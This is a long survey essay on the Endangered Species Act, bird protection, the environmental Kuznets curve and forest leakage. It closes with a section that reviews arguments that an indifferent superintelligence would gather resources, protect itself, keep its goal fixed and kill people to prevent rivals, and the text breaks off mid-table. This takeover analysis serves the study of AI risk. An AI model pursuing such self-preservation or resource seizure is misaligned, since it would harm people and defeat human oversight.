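Private owners who apply for permits no longer have to describe or offset damage to habitat, and those whose work harms animals only by damaging their habitat need no permit. Section 7 still applies, and earlier permits remain valid.

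The old definition had also created a market in which developers who needed permits paid specialist companies to restore habitat elsewhere. Commenters estimated that about $483 million had gone into this work. The agencies replied that companies had no right to income from an unlawful requirement. That reply is consistent with their reading of the Act, but it also shows how much of the payment for habitat depended on a legal duty, since few developers would otherwise have bought habitat for kit foxes.

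Several conservation groups sued on the day the government published the rule, arguing that the Act itself prohibits harming species through habitat destruction (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration*, 2026). A coalition of states sued on 9 September. Former agency directors from both parties also condemned the changes (Price, *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*, 2026). The courts had not resolved the main challenges by 31 October (Jones, *ESA Take Rule Narrows Wildlife Protection*, 2026), so the narrower reading remained in force.

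The administration has also repealed the "blanket rule", which automatically extended the ban on take from endangered species to threatened ones, a less serious category. Fortozo (2026) reported in *Greens sue to overturn repeal of ESA blanket rule* that environmental groups are challenging that too.

### Birds that die by accident

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 makes it a crime to kill most native birds "by any means or in any manner" without permission, and prosecutors need not prove intent for an ordinary offence. From the 1970s, prosecutors used the Act against companies whose oil pits, power lines and pesticides killed birds. In 2012, BP agreed to pay $100 million under the Act for birds that died in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

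Courts disagreed about whether the Migratory Bird Treaty Act covered accidental killing. In 2015 a federal appeals court overturned the oil refiner CITGO's convictions for the deaths of birds in uncovered tanks, relying partly on Scalia's account of what "take" means. The judges worried that the government's reading would make people criminals if their cats, cars or large windows killed birds.

The government then changed its position with almost every change of president:

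| Date | Position on accidental killing |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The outgoing Obama administration issues a legal opinion that it is a crime |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration replaces it with an opinion that it is not |
| August 2020 | A federal judge strikes down the Trump opinion |
| January 2021 | The Trump administration puts its view into a regulation |
| October 2021 | The Biden administration revokes the regulation |
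| April 2025 | The second Trump administration restores the 2017 opinion that it is not a crime |

The worry about windows is reasonable, since buildings kill hundreds of millions of birds a year in the United States. Defenders of the broad reading answer that prosecutors mostly pursued companies that had ignored warnings and cheap precautions, such as putting a net over an oil pit. But that defense relies on trusting prosecutors not to use most of the power they claim. The bird law has no general permit for accidental killing like the one Congress added to the Endangered Species Act. The Biden administration planned to create one but never did. Without one, officials must choose between a ban that covers nearly all killing and one that covers only deliberate killing.

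Even the broad reading protects birds mainly from direct physical dangers. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that logging the forest where spotted owls lived did not violate the bird law, because destroying the birds' habitat did not count as taking them.

### Cutting the trees before the birds arrive

While the definition of harm was in force, it gave landowners a reason to keep endangered animals from moving in. An owner could not legally cut down a forest that red-cockaded woodpeckers were using, but could cut it down before they arrived. In 1996 the National Association of Home Builders called keeping land unsuitable for protected species the "scorched earth" technique.

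In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners did this in North Carolina. The woodpecker suited the test because it usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner can keep it away by cutting the trees young. The government's 1985 guidelines required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Protecting 200 acres cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

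In their model, an owner cuts early if

p(B − A) > C

where p is the chance that woodpeckers will arrive and the government will find them, B is the value of the timber at the normal time, A is what the land would earn under restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting too soon. Suppose the timber will be worth $100,000, the restricted land would earn $20,000 from uses such as hunting, and cutting early costs $5,000. If p is 10 per cent, waiting carries an expected loss of $8,000, so the owner cuts. If p is 5 per cent, the expected loss is only $4,000 and the owner waits.

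Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 randomly selected plots of private forest, conducted in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They compared harvesting on plots with many colonies nearby to harvesting on plots with few, allowing for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site, the type of owner and the value of the timber.

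The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand during the period was 44.1 per cent with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies, the average for the region where woodpeckers were most common. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if a tenth of them cut at 40 years instead of 70. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his rotation from 80 years to 40.

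They estimated that early cutting destroyed about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of potential habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies if the land was otherwise suitable. In the Sandhills, where the birds were most common, the habitat destroyed was enough for 21 to 67 colonies. That is a large number compared with the 84 colonies known on private land there in the early 1980s, but the habitat destroyed was only about 2 to 6 per cent of the area's private pine forest old enough for the birds.

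The study is good evidence that some owners cut early, but it does not show how many did. The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5, where one might expect the strongest reaction. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already under restrictions, which would have hidden the effect. Zhang also found, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut.

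The Act's restrictions also saved trees that woodpeckers were already using. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how many, so the study does not show that the Act did more harm than good. Lueck and Michael (2004) found that the Act reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where public foresters had less to gain from cutting first.

Early cutting is lawful and may kill no bird, but it is not incidental. The owners cut early because the law had made the birds an obstacle, and they would have left the trees standing if there had been no woodpeckers in the region.

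### Safe harbor

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Red-cockaded Woodpecker Safe Harbor Program* explains that many landowners had feared that good management would attract the birds and so bring regulation. In 1995 the government began offering landowners in the North Carolina Sandhills a deal to address this problem. An owner agrees to maintain enough habitat for the woodpeckers already on the land, called the baseline, and often to manage the forest in ways that help them. In return, the owner faces no new restrictions if more birds come.

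Suppose a forest has two groups of woodpeckers when its owner joins and five groups ten years later. The owner can still cut the trees that the three new groups use, as long as the original two keep their habitat. In terms of the model, new arrivals no longer reduce the value of the timber, so the owner has no reason to keep them out.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015) reported that by 2015 owners had enrolled almost 2.5 million acres in safe harbor, which benefited 835 groups of woodpeckers. In their later study, Lueck and Michael found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. Safe harbor probably helped, but it began only in the mid-1990s, and the government had already proposed in 1992 to halve the old forest that owners had to protect for each colony.

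The number of woodpecker groups has risen from about 4,700 in 1995 to roughly 7,800, and in 2024 the government reclassified the species from endangered to threatened. Much of the increase was on military bases and national forests, where section 7 applied and safe harbor was unnecessary.

Safe harbor gives the extra birds no lasting protection, because an owner who gets a good offer for the timber may go back to the baseline. It works best where having birds costs the owner little. The 2026 rule could also make early cutting pointless, since an owner who may lawfully destroy occupied habitat has no reason to hurry, but it does so by removing most of the protection that owners feared.

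### How well has the Act worked?

Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They assumed that a listed species would have a 67 per cent chance of dying out within a century without protection. Species had been listed for 25 years on average, so about 17 per cent would have died out by then without protection. They found only four confirmed extinctions among species last seen after listing, and 22 possible ones.

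The figure of 291 depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the true risk were 30 per cent a century, the same method would give about 130. The method also attributes every species' survival to the Act, though other laws, local charities or luck may have saved some. Greenwald and colleagues work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the Act and is suing over the definition of harm. Their estimate covers the whole Act, so it does not show how many species the ban on habitat destruction saved.

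Critics point out that few species have recovered. *Too few, too late* (2022) counts 54 in 48 years, out of more than 1,600 on the list. The critics conclude that the Act restricts landowners without doing much for wildlife, and the woodpecker study suggests a plausible reason why.

Defenders reply that recovery takes longer than most species have had. Birds had been on the list for 36 years on average, while their official recovery plans allowed 63 years for recovery. Many species were also close to extinction when protection began. Of the 19 lost species for which Greenwald and colleagues found a population estimate at listing, 13 had fewer than 100 individuals left. Decisions on listing are supposed to take two years but have taken 12 on average, and 47 species died out during the wait.

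Both sides are partly right, and government spending on recovery may explain much of the difference. In 2007 Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina compared listed species with similar unlisted ones. Listing helped when the government also spent substantial sums on recovery. Without that spending, listed species did worse on average than unlisted ones, as one would expect if landowners were clearing habitat to avoid the law. Greenwald and colleagues cite an estimate that spending on recovery is only about 3 per cent of what the government's plans call for.

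The Act also does not protect unlisted species. It protected 1,682 species in January 2026, and *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) identified another 2,204 that may need protection. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) counts three new listings since January 2025, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973.

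### Which species get the money

In the 1990s the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman studied how government agencies divided their spending among listed species. Ten species, all birds or mammals, received more than half of the money that could be traced to a particular species. They included the bald eagle, the grizzly bear, the Florida panther and the red-cockaded woodpecker. Spending tended to be higher for larger animals and lower for the species in greatest danger.

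Some of the differences in spending between species have a practical explanation. A panther needs far more land than a snail, and agencies also spent more on animals in conflict with development, such as the spotted owl. But Metrick and Weitzman concluded that a species' size and appeal influenced spending more than scientific measures such as how endangered or distinctive it was.

The Associated Press reported in 2023 that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion spent each year on endangered species went to salmon and steelhead trout, while the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100 in 2020. People like to catch and eat salmon and trout, unlike the snail darter.

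The law itself also protects animals more than plants. More than half of the listed species are plants, but section 9 generally lets landowners destroy endangered plants on their own land unless state law forbids it.

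## Whether richer societies spare more nature, from 1991

Rich countries can more easily afford to protect a species, or to give up a dam or a housing estate, than poor ones can. In the 1990s many economists concluded that growth would eventually repair much of the environmental damage it had caused. City air in rich countries is much cleaner than it was in 1960, and many of these countries have been gaining forest for a century or more. But much of that forest grew back because the land was no longer worth farming, and some of the clearing moved to poorer countries.

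### Grossman and Krueger's curve

In 1991 the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating a free-trade agreement, and environmental groups warned that the resulting growth would pollute Mexico. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger tested this by comparing air pollution in cities around the world. Sulphur dioxide and smoke levels rose with national income per person up to about $4,000 or $5,000, then fell. Mexico's income per person was already close to that level, so they argued that further growth would probably make its air cleaner.

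In 1995 they published a larger study that included pollutants in rivers. Most pollutants peaked at incomes below $8,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. Bacteria from sewage peaked just under that figure, and nitrates, which come largely from fertiliser, peaked at about $10,500.

Economists named this rise and fall the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested in 1955 that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop. The World Bank popularized the idea in 1992. The same year, the economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote that for most countries, becoming rich was "the best – and probably the only – way to attain a decent environment".

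In *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, Stern (2015) traces the usual explanation to the early 1990s. The explanation is that growth affects pollution in several ways at once. A bigger economy pollutes more if nothing else changes. But as it grows, it may move from heavy industry into services and adopt cleaner technology, partly because richer voters demand it. Pollution falls once these changes outweigh the increase in output.

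To find the curve in data, economists usually fit an equation of this kind:

ln E = a + b₁ ln Y + b₂ (ln Y)²

Here E is pollution, Y is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm. The term a allows for fixed differences between countries and for changes over time that affect all of them. The economists then look for the values of b₁ and b₂ that fit the data best. Pollution rises and then falls if b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. At the peak, a little more income makes no difference to pollution, which happens when b₁ + 2b₂ ln Y = 0. The turning point is therefore

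Y = exp(−b₁ / 2b₂)

Suppose b₁ is 3.4 and b₂ is −0.20. Pollution then peaks when ln Y is 8.5, an income of about $4,900. In a country with an income of $1,000, a 1 per cent rise in income increases pollution by about 0.6 per cent. In a country with an income of $20,000, it reduces pollution by about 0.6 per cent.

If b₂ is −0.17 instead, the turning point rises to about $22,000. A small error in fitting the curve can therefore move the peak from an income that a poor country will soon pass to one that it may not reach for generations.

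### Stern's criticism

Estimates for sulphur dioxide have varied even more. In 1994 Thomas Selden and Daqing Song used countries' total emissions instead of concentrations in city air, and found a peak at a much higher income. Factories and people tend to spread out from city centres as a country gets richer, so city air can improve while the country's total emissions rise. In 2001 Stern and Michael Common used data that included more poor countries, and the peak nearly disappeared.

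| Sulphur dioxide data | Turning point, income per person |
|---|---|
| Concentrations in city air (Grossman and Krueger) | $4,000 to $5,000 |
| National emissions (Selden and Song) | about $10,400 |
| National emissions, rich countries only (Stern and Common) | about $9,000 |
| National emissions, rich and poor countries (Stern and Common) | over $100,000 |

These studies used dollars of different years, but inflation explains only a little of the range. Economists who reran Grossman and Krueger's analysis on updated data found that reasonable changes in method could move or remove the turning points.

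Another problem is that income and pollution both drift over time, and two drifting series can seem related when they are not. Verbeke and De Clercq generated many unrelated artificial series, tested them for the curve, and found it in 40 per cent of cases.

To avoid this problem, Stern compared how fast pollution grew in each country with how fast income grew. A 1 per cent rise in income typically brought a 0.85 to 0.9 per cent rise in emissions from industry and energy, with no turning point within the range of the data. Fine particles in the air had a turning point near the average income, though the estimate was imprecise. Stern concluded that the curve works best for concentrations of the pollutants that Grossman and Krueger first studied.

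He also found that sulphur emissions tended to fall by 1 per cent or more a year in a typical country with no growth, probably because of cleaner technology. If this fall is 1.2 per cent a year and each 1 per cent of growth adds 0.9 per cent, emissions fall by 0.3 per cent a year in a rich country growing at 1 per cent and rise by 4.2 per cent in a poorer country growing at 6 per cent. Across countries this can look like a curve, but the rich country's emissions are falling because its economy is growing slowly, and they would rise if it grew faster than about 1.3 per cent a year.

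Carbon dioxide emissions have since begun to fall in many rich countries. In 2019 Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues studied 18 developed economies whose emissions fell between 2005 and 2015, even counting emissions from making imported goods. They attributed the fall to renewable energy and to lower energy use, which they attributed partly to slow economic growth. These findings fit Stern's account better than the idea that growth itself cuts emissions above a certain income. Global emissions were still rising in 2025.

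The evidence for the curve is also weak for forests. Nemat Shafik, whose research the World Bank had relied on in 1992, found no relation between income and deforestation. In 2013 Johanna Choumert and colleagues reviewed 69 later studies containing 547 estimates. Much of the early work supported a curve, but studies after 2001 were less likely to find one.

The curve cannot hold in its simple form for biodiversity, because extinction is permanent, unlike air pollution, which a city can clean up in a few years. At best, the rate of loss could fall as countries get richer. In 2003, Simon Dietz and Neil Adger looked for a curve in tropical countries and did not find one, although richer countries put more effort into conservation.

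### Whose lungs

Economic theory suggests why the curve appears for city smoke and not for much else. In a simple model that Stern describes, growth increases pollution if and only if

1/σ > η

where σ is how easily producers can replace polluting inputs with other ones, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get more of it. If σ is 0.5, the left side is 2. When η is 1.5, people still want more goods badly enough to put up with more pollution. If η rises to 3 as they get richer, they would rather have cleaner air than more goods, and pollution falls.

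The model assumes that whoever chooses the level of pollution takes all of the damage into account. That is roughly true of a city whose voters breathe its smoke, but much less true of carbon dioxide, which mostly harms people in other countries or later generations. Wild animals have no part in the decision. Rising incomes make people more willing to pay to avoid harm to themselves, but whether they also pay to avoid harming others, including animals, depends on how much they care about those others or on what the law requires.

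### How forests come back

Forests can grow back even where nobody is trying to protect them. In 1992 the geographer Alexander Mather used the term "forest transition" for a country's change from net loss of forest to net gain. *Outlook on a Worldwide Forest Transition* describes the classical version, in which people clear forest up to a certain point, and the forest then expands and eventually levels off. In 2005 Thomas Rudel and colleagues described two main routes to this change.

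On the first route, economic development draws workers off the farms. Suppose a hectare of hillside yields crops worth $300 a year and takes ten days' work. When labour costs $10 a day, the farmer makes $200. If a new factory pushes wages up to $35 a day, the farmer would lose $50 on the same crops and gives up the field. A hectare in the valley that yields $900 for the same work still makes $550, so the farmer keeps ploughing it. Forest therefore tends to return to steep, stony or remote land, similar to the land that governments have found easiest to reserve.

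On the second route, a country has so little forest left that wood becomes scarce or floods and erosion get worse, so landowners and governments plant trees. The two routes often work together, as *Forest resources of nations in relation to human well-being* notes, but they can also work against each other.

France followed both. Forest covered about a sixth of the country around 1830 and covers nearly a third today. Villagers left the mountains for the cities, coal replaced firewood, and railways brought in grain from more fertile regions, so bushes and then trees spread over the old terraces and pastures.

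The French government also planted forests, with some harm to people already using the land. In the Landes, in the south-west, shepherds grazed their flocks on wet common heath. A law of 1857 required the local councils to drain the heath and plant it, mostly with pines for timber and resin. The shepherds lost their pasture to what became one of the largest planted forests in Europe. In the Alps and Pyrenees, the state replanted slopes to prevent floods, and herders protested.

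Vietnam went through the change much faster. According to official figures, forest covered 43 per cent of the country in 1943, about 28 per cent in 1990 and 42 per cent in 2024. In the early 1990s the government restricted logging, banned log exports and began giving households long-term rights to forest land. In 1998 it began a programme to plant or restore five million hectares. Meanwhile, many farmers were growing more rice in the valleys and needed the hillsides less. Nearly a third of Vietnam's forest now consists of plantations, many of them acacia that owners cut for wood chips within a few years.

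### Clearing that moved abroad

A country that stops cutting its own trees may import wood instead. This is leakage through trade, and it is harder to detect than loggers moving to forest next to a reserve.

In 2010 Patrick Meyfroidt, Rudel and Eric Lambin measured it in six developing countries whose forests were expanding: China, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India and Vietnam. All except India had shifted some of their demand for land abroad. Mongabay's *Good stewards of forests at home outsource deforestation abroad* (2010) reports that for every 100 acres these five countries reforested, people cut 22 acres in other countries, and 52 acres in the last five years of the study.

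In an earlier study of Vietnam, Meyfroidt and Lambin had estimated that wood cut abroad equalled about 39 per cent of the regrowth in the country's forests between 1987 and 2006. About half of the imported wood was illegal. But Vietnam exported much of the wood as furniture and other goods, so customers in other countries share some of the responsibility.

This earlier research showed that countries with growing forests were using more land abroad, but *Deforestation displaced* (Pendrill, Persson and colleagues, 2019) points out that it did not show whether anyone had cleared forest to provide that land. Imported soybeans, for example, may come from a field that farmers cleared a century ago.

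To fill the gap, they first estimated what replaced the forest in each tropical and subtropical country. They assumed that new cropland takes over pasture first and then forest, and that new pasture and tree plantations mostly take over forest. They divided the forest cleared for cropland among crops according to how fast each crop's area was growing. They then used trade statistics to trace the beef, soybeans, palm oil and other products to the countries that consumed them.

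Between 2005 and 2013, farming and tree plantations accounted for about 5.5 million hectares of forest loss a year in these countries, or 62 per cent of the total. About a quarter of this loss came from producing exports, and 79 per cent of those exports went to countries whose own forests were already stable or growing. The forest loss linked to these imports offset about a third of the forest that the importing countries gained.

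Countries vary widely around this average. Britain gained about 17,000 hectares of forest a year between 2010 and 2013, but its imports caused the loss of about 31,000 hectares elsewhere. The United States did better, gaining 275,000 hectares while its imports caused the loss of 64,000, according to Our World in Data's *Exporting deforestation*.

These comparisons understate the harm to wildlife, because a hectare of tropical forest usually holds far more species than a hectare of new woodland in England. In 2025 Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove estimated how 24 developed countries had affected 7,593 species of forest vertebrates between 2001 and 2015. Deforestation abroad to supply these countries accounted for 13.3 per cent of the habitat the species lost. On average, each country did about 15 times as much damage abroad as at home.

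The method can go wrong in particular places. In April 2026, Nature published a criticism by Dominic Martin and colleagues, together with a reply. They dispute the claim that vanilla exports are a major cause of biodiversity loss in Madagascar (Wageningen University, *Vanilla and biodiversity loss*, 2026). They think most of the forest loss there comes from families who clear small plots to grow rice and move on when the soil needs a rest (Wyss Academy, *Getting the diagnosis right*, 2026). Dividing up forest loss by how fast each crop is expanding could attribute too much of it to a new export crop if farmers plant that crop on land they had already cleared. Official statistics also tend to miss food that families grow for themselves.

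Other researchers think the usual estimates are too low. According to Global Plant Council's *Land use in tropical regions*, a team from the Technical University of Munich and ETH Zurich tracked farm exports from 1995 to 2022 and concluded that those from tropical regions did three times as much harm to biodiversity as people had assumed. Rural 21's *Biodiversity loss from trade worse than expected* lists China as the largest importer, with 26 per cent, followed by the United States with 16 per cent. Europe took only 8 per cent. Meanwhile, farming in importing countries such as Spain and Italy did less damage to local wildlife than before.

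Richer countries are therefore responsible for part of the clearing in the tropics, but a smaller part than many of their critics suggest. Pendrill and colleagues linked about three-quarters of the clearing they could explain to domestic consumers. Pasture for cattle was the largest cause, and only 11 per cent of the beef it produced was for export. *The global deforestation footprint of agriculture and forestry* (West, Rabeschini and Singh, 2025) also lists Brazil and Indonesia, alongside China, the United States and Europe, among the economies responsible for most of the deforestation caused by commodity production. If rich countries stopped importing beef and soybeans, most of the clearing would probably continue.

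Conservation projects in rich countries can cause leakage too. Balmford, Ball and Balmford (2025), in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, compared two hypothetical projects that turn farmland back into habitat. On a soybean farm in Brazil, the gain for wildlife would be about five times the harm from growing the soybeans elsewhere. On ordinary cropland in Britain, the harm abroad would be about five times the gain at home. They also cite a study of 423 protected areas in East Africa, where forest just outside the boundaries often disappeared faster than the regional average, especially around the national parks that had best protected the forest inside. It is hard to prove the parks caused this, since people may have settled near them for other reasons.

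Stern reports that the movement of polluting factories to poorer countries explains little, if any, of the fall in rich countries' pollution. Forests seem to be more vulnerable to leakage. A power station can fit a filter and keep producing as much electricity, but a farmer who turns a field into a wood stops producing food there. Unless farmers get more from the remaining fields or people eat less of some foods, the food has to come from other land.

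### What grows back

Satellite maps and national statistics often count a plantation as forest, but many forest animals cannot live in one. After disastrous floods in 1998, China expanded its replanting programme, the largest in the world, by paying farmers to plant trees on sloping cropland. In 2016 Fangyuan Hua and colleagues found that most of the new forests contained only one kind of tree or a very simple mixture. In Sichuan, bird diversity was slightly higher in the mixed forests than in the cropland they had replaced, but lower in the single-species plantations. Bees did much worse in both than in cropland, probably because the new forests had few flowers. No type of new forest came close to the diversity of native forest.

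Forest that grows back by itself usually does better. In 2019, Danaë Rozendaal and colleagues reported that regrowing forests in Latin America had about 80 per cent as many tree species as old forest after 20 years. However, they were mostly different species, and the original mixture would take centuries to return. Some species will not come back if no old forest survives nearby to supply seeds and animals.

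So abandoning a field can do more for wildlife than a government planting trees on it, but only if people leave it alone for long enough. *Redefining “abandoned” agricultural land in the context of reforestation* points out that a farmer may just be resting the land for several years. In 2022 Christopher Crawford and colleagues tracked abandoned cropland at 11 sites on four continents, using satellite images from 1987 to 2017. The fields stayed abandoned for only about 14 years on average. The researchers expected that at most of the sites, farmers would plough up more than half of the abandoned land again within 30 years.

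The world as a whole is still losing forest, though more slowly than before. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 assessment, forests cover 4.14 billion hectares, or about 32 per cent of all land. People cleared 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025, compared with 17.6 million in the 1990s. New forest grew on 6.8 million hectares a year, leaving a net loss of 4.1 million. The net figure is based on area alone, so a hectare of young eucalyptus offsets the loss of a hectare of ancient rainforest.

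### Neglect and restraint

People spare land by neglect when they leave it to nature because using it would be unprofitable, and by restraint when they choose not to use it even though they could profit. A fox has the same wood to live in either way, at least for a while. The difference matters when crop prices rise, because an owner who spared the wood only by neglect then has no reason to leave it standing.

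Russia is a clear example of land spared through neglect. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, farms lost their subsidies, and farmers in Russia and its neighbours abandoned tens of millions of hectares. Young forest spread over much of this land. Russians were getting poorer at the time, so rising incomes and growing concern for nature cannot explain the change. When farming became more profitable in the 2000s, farmers began to plough some of the better land again.

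Much of the regrowth in France and on the old farms of the north-eastern United States also resulted from neglect. The stony fields that settlers had cleared in New England could not compete once railways brought grain from the Midwest. Pendrill and colleagues cite this as an early case of displacement within a single country, because forest returned to the Northeast partly thanks to food and timber from other regions.

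A rule that keeps land out of use may have little to do with sparing nature. From 1992 the European Union required larger grain farms to leave part of their land unplanted to qualify for subsidies, because Europe was producing more grain than it could sell. Birds fed and nested on the idle fields. The EU suspended the requirement in 2007, when grain became scarce and expensive, and abolished it the following year.

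To identify restraint, researchers need to know what the land would have earned, whether people kept off it when prices rose, and whether they bought the same products from elsewhere instead. The Brazilian Amazon offers unusually good evidence. Loggers and farmers cleared nearly 28,000 square kilometres of forest there in 2004 and fewer than 5,000 in 2012. During those years the government created reserves, used satellites to catch illegal clearing and cut off credit to offenders. From 2006, major traders also agreed not to buy soybeans from newly cleared land.

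Part of the early fall in clearing came from lower prices for beef and soybeans. Juliano Assunção and colleagues separated the effect of prices from that of the new policies by comparing districts where the two had different effects. They estimated in 2015 that the policies had prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of clearing between 2005 and 2009, or 56 per cent of what would otherwise have happened. Much of that land was worth clearing, so the government, at least, was showing restraint. Many of the ranchers would have gone on clearing if they had expected to go unpunished.

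Brazil restrained clearing with an average income far below western Europe's, but the restraint was easy to weaken. Clearing began to rise after 2012 and reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021 under President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government had cut back enforcement. It fell again after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023, to about 5,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2025. Average income changed much less over those years than clearing did, which suggests that government policy mattered more than income.

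Neglect and restraint can also work together. Wolves have spread back across much of Europe, where there were at least 21,500 of them by 2022. Farmers had abandoned many of the hills, leaving more cover and more deer, and laws passed since the 1970s largely stopped hunters from killing wolves as earlier generations had. As the wolves moved closer to farms and killed more sheep, farmers pressed for more freedom to shoot them, and in 2025 the European Union reduced the wolves' legal protection.

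Rich countries could show restraint abroad by refusing to buy goods from newly cleared land, even if that made food more expensive. The European Union passed a law in 2023 to ban the sale of beef, soybeans, palm oil, wood, cocoa, coffee and rubber from land deforested after 2020. Governments and companies in Europe and elsewhere objected to the cost and paperwork, and the EU has repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies to comply.

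## Why trade protects only those worth dealing with, 2008 to 2024

People have destroyed the habitat of many species that they had nothing against. Since 2008, several writers on AI have argued that a superintelligence might destroy humanity in the same way. Some critics reply that it would do better to trade with people, because even a country that is better at making everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. But that gain is relative to the two countries leaving each other alone, and a superintelligence might also be able to take what people have.

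### Harm without hatred

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a talk at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008, and later posted a transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal from changing and gather resources, because each of these would help it reach the goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested an extreme example, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the whole Earth to build computers.

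In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for their atoms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, so nobody should assume it would be kind. *Malignant AI failure mode* explains one danger he described, "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI ruins humanity's long-term prospects by turning much of the universe within its reach into infrastructure for some goal. His best-known example is an AI tasked with making paperclips, which keeps converting matter into paperclips because its goal has no stopping point.

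Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives three main reasons why an AI that was indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn living things for energy. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors or take the Sun apart, and Earth would freeze. And it might kill people to prevent them from building another superintelligence that could compete with it.

These reasons fall into different classes under the absence test. An AI that wanted living things for fuel would be worse off if Earth were barren, so burning them would be expropriation. It would build the same solar collectors around the Sun even if Earth were barren, so the resulting freeze on Earth would be incidental displacement. Killing people to prevent a rival would be the removal of an obstacle.

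Fuel is probably the weakest of the three reasons. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites figures of roughly 100 million joules in the living matter on an average square metre of land, and 10 million joules a day from sunlight. Burning everything alive on land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The atoms in human bodies are worth even less, since people make up less than one part in 10 trillion of Earth's mass. Soares answers that an early boost could still be valuable, because an AI that expands sooner can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

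Industrial by-products could kill people long before an AI built anything around the Sun. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important and plausible danger than the loss of sunlight.

Waste heat shows how this could happen. People now use about 20 trillion watts of energy, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If automated factories running on nuclear fusion started at today's human total and doubled their energy use every year, their heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in less than ten years. That would warm the planet by roughly 6°C, before counting the further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. The factories would give off the same heat on an empty planet, so this too would be incidental displacement.

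### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the final state of each one. The agent tries to maximise the total:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

An agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. If the agent can get more resources out of such a region than it puts in, and those resources would let it score higher elsewhere, then every best plan provably involves taking them. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as its score would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

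They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are 50 zeros in the regions the agent cares about and 10 bits in a region where humans live, which it doesn't care about. If it leaves the humans alone, it must burn 25 zeros to convert the other 25. If it burns the humans' 10 bits first, it ends up with 30 ones instead of 25.

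If the agent instead has 5,000 zeros of its own, leaving the humans alone yields 2,500 ones, and burning their region yields 2,505. The agent still gains five ones by taking the humans' bits, although it is a hundred times richer. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that powerful AIs would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Abundance elsewhere would protect people only if taking their region used more resources than it yielded.

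Burning a bit takes no effort in this toy universe, whereas clearing an inhabited planet would take work and might provoke resistance. The model also assumes the agent always finds the best plan, and it represents other powerful agents only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether most goals lead to gathering resources. *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires, but Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to its choosing to acquire resources. A critic objected that his models contain nothing like the actions in question, such as building a power station that can serve many goals. This is a serious objection, because resources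 are useful for so many goals by making further actions possible. Even so, Gallow's result is a reason not to treat it as certain that an agent would seek resources.

### Hot dogs and buns

In 2007 the engineer J. Storrs Hall suggested that powerful AIs would behave ethically to benefit from trade and comparative advantage. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation, like resources, would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

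A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it can produce that good at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if it is worse at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) explains the idea with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

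| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours of labour to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
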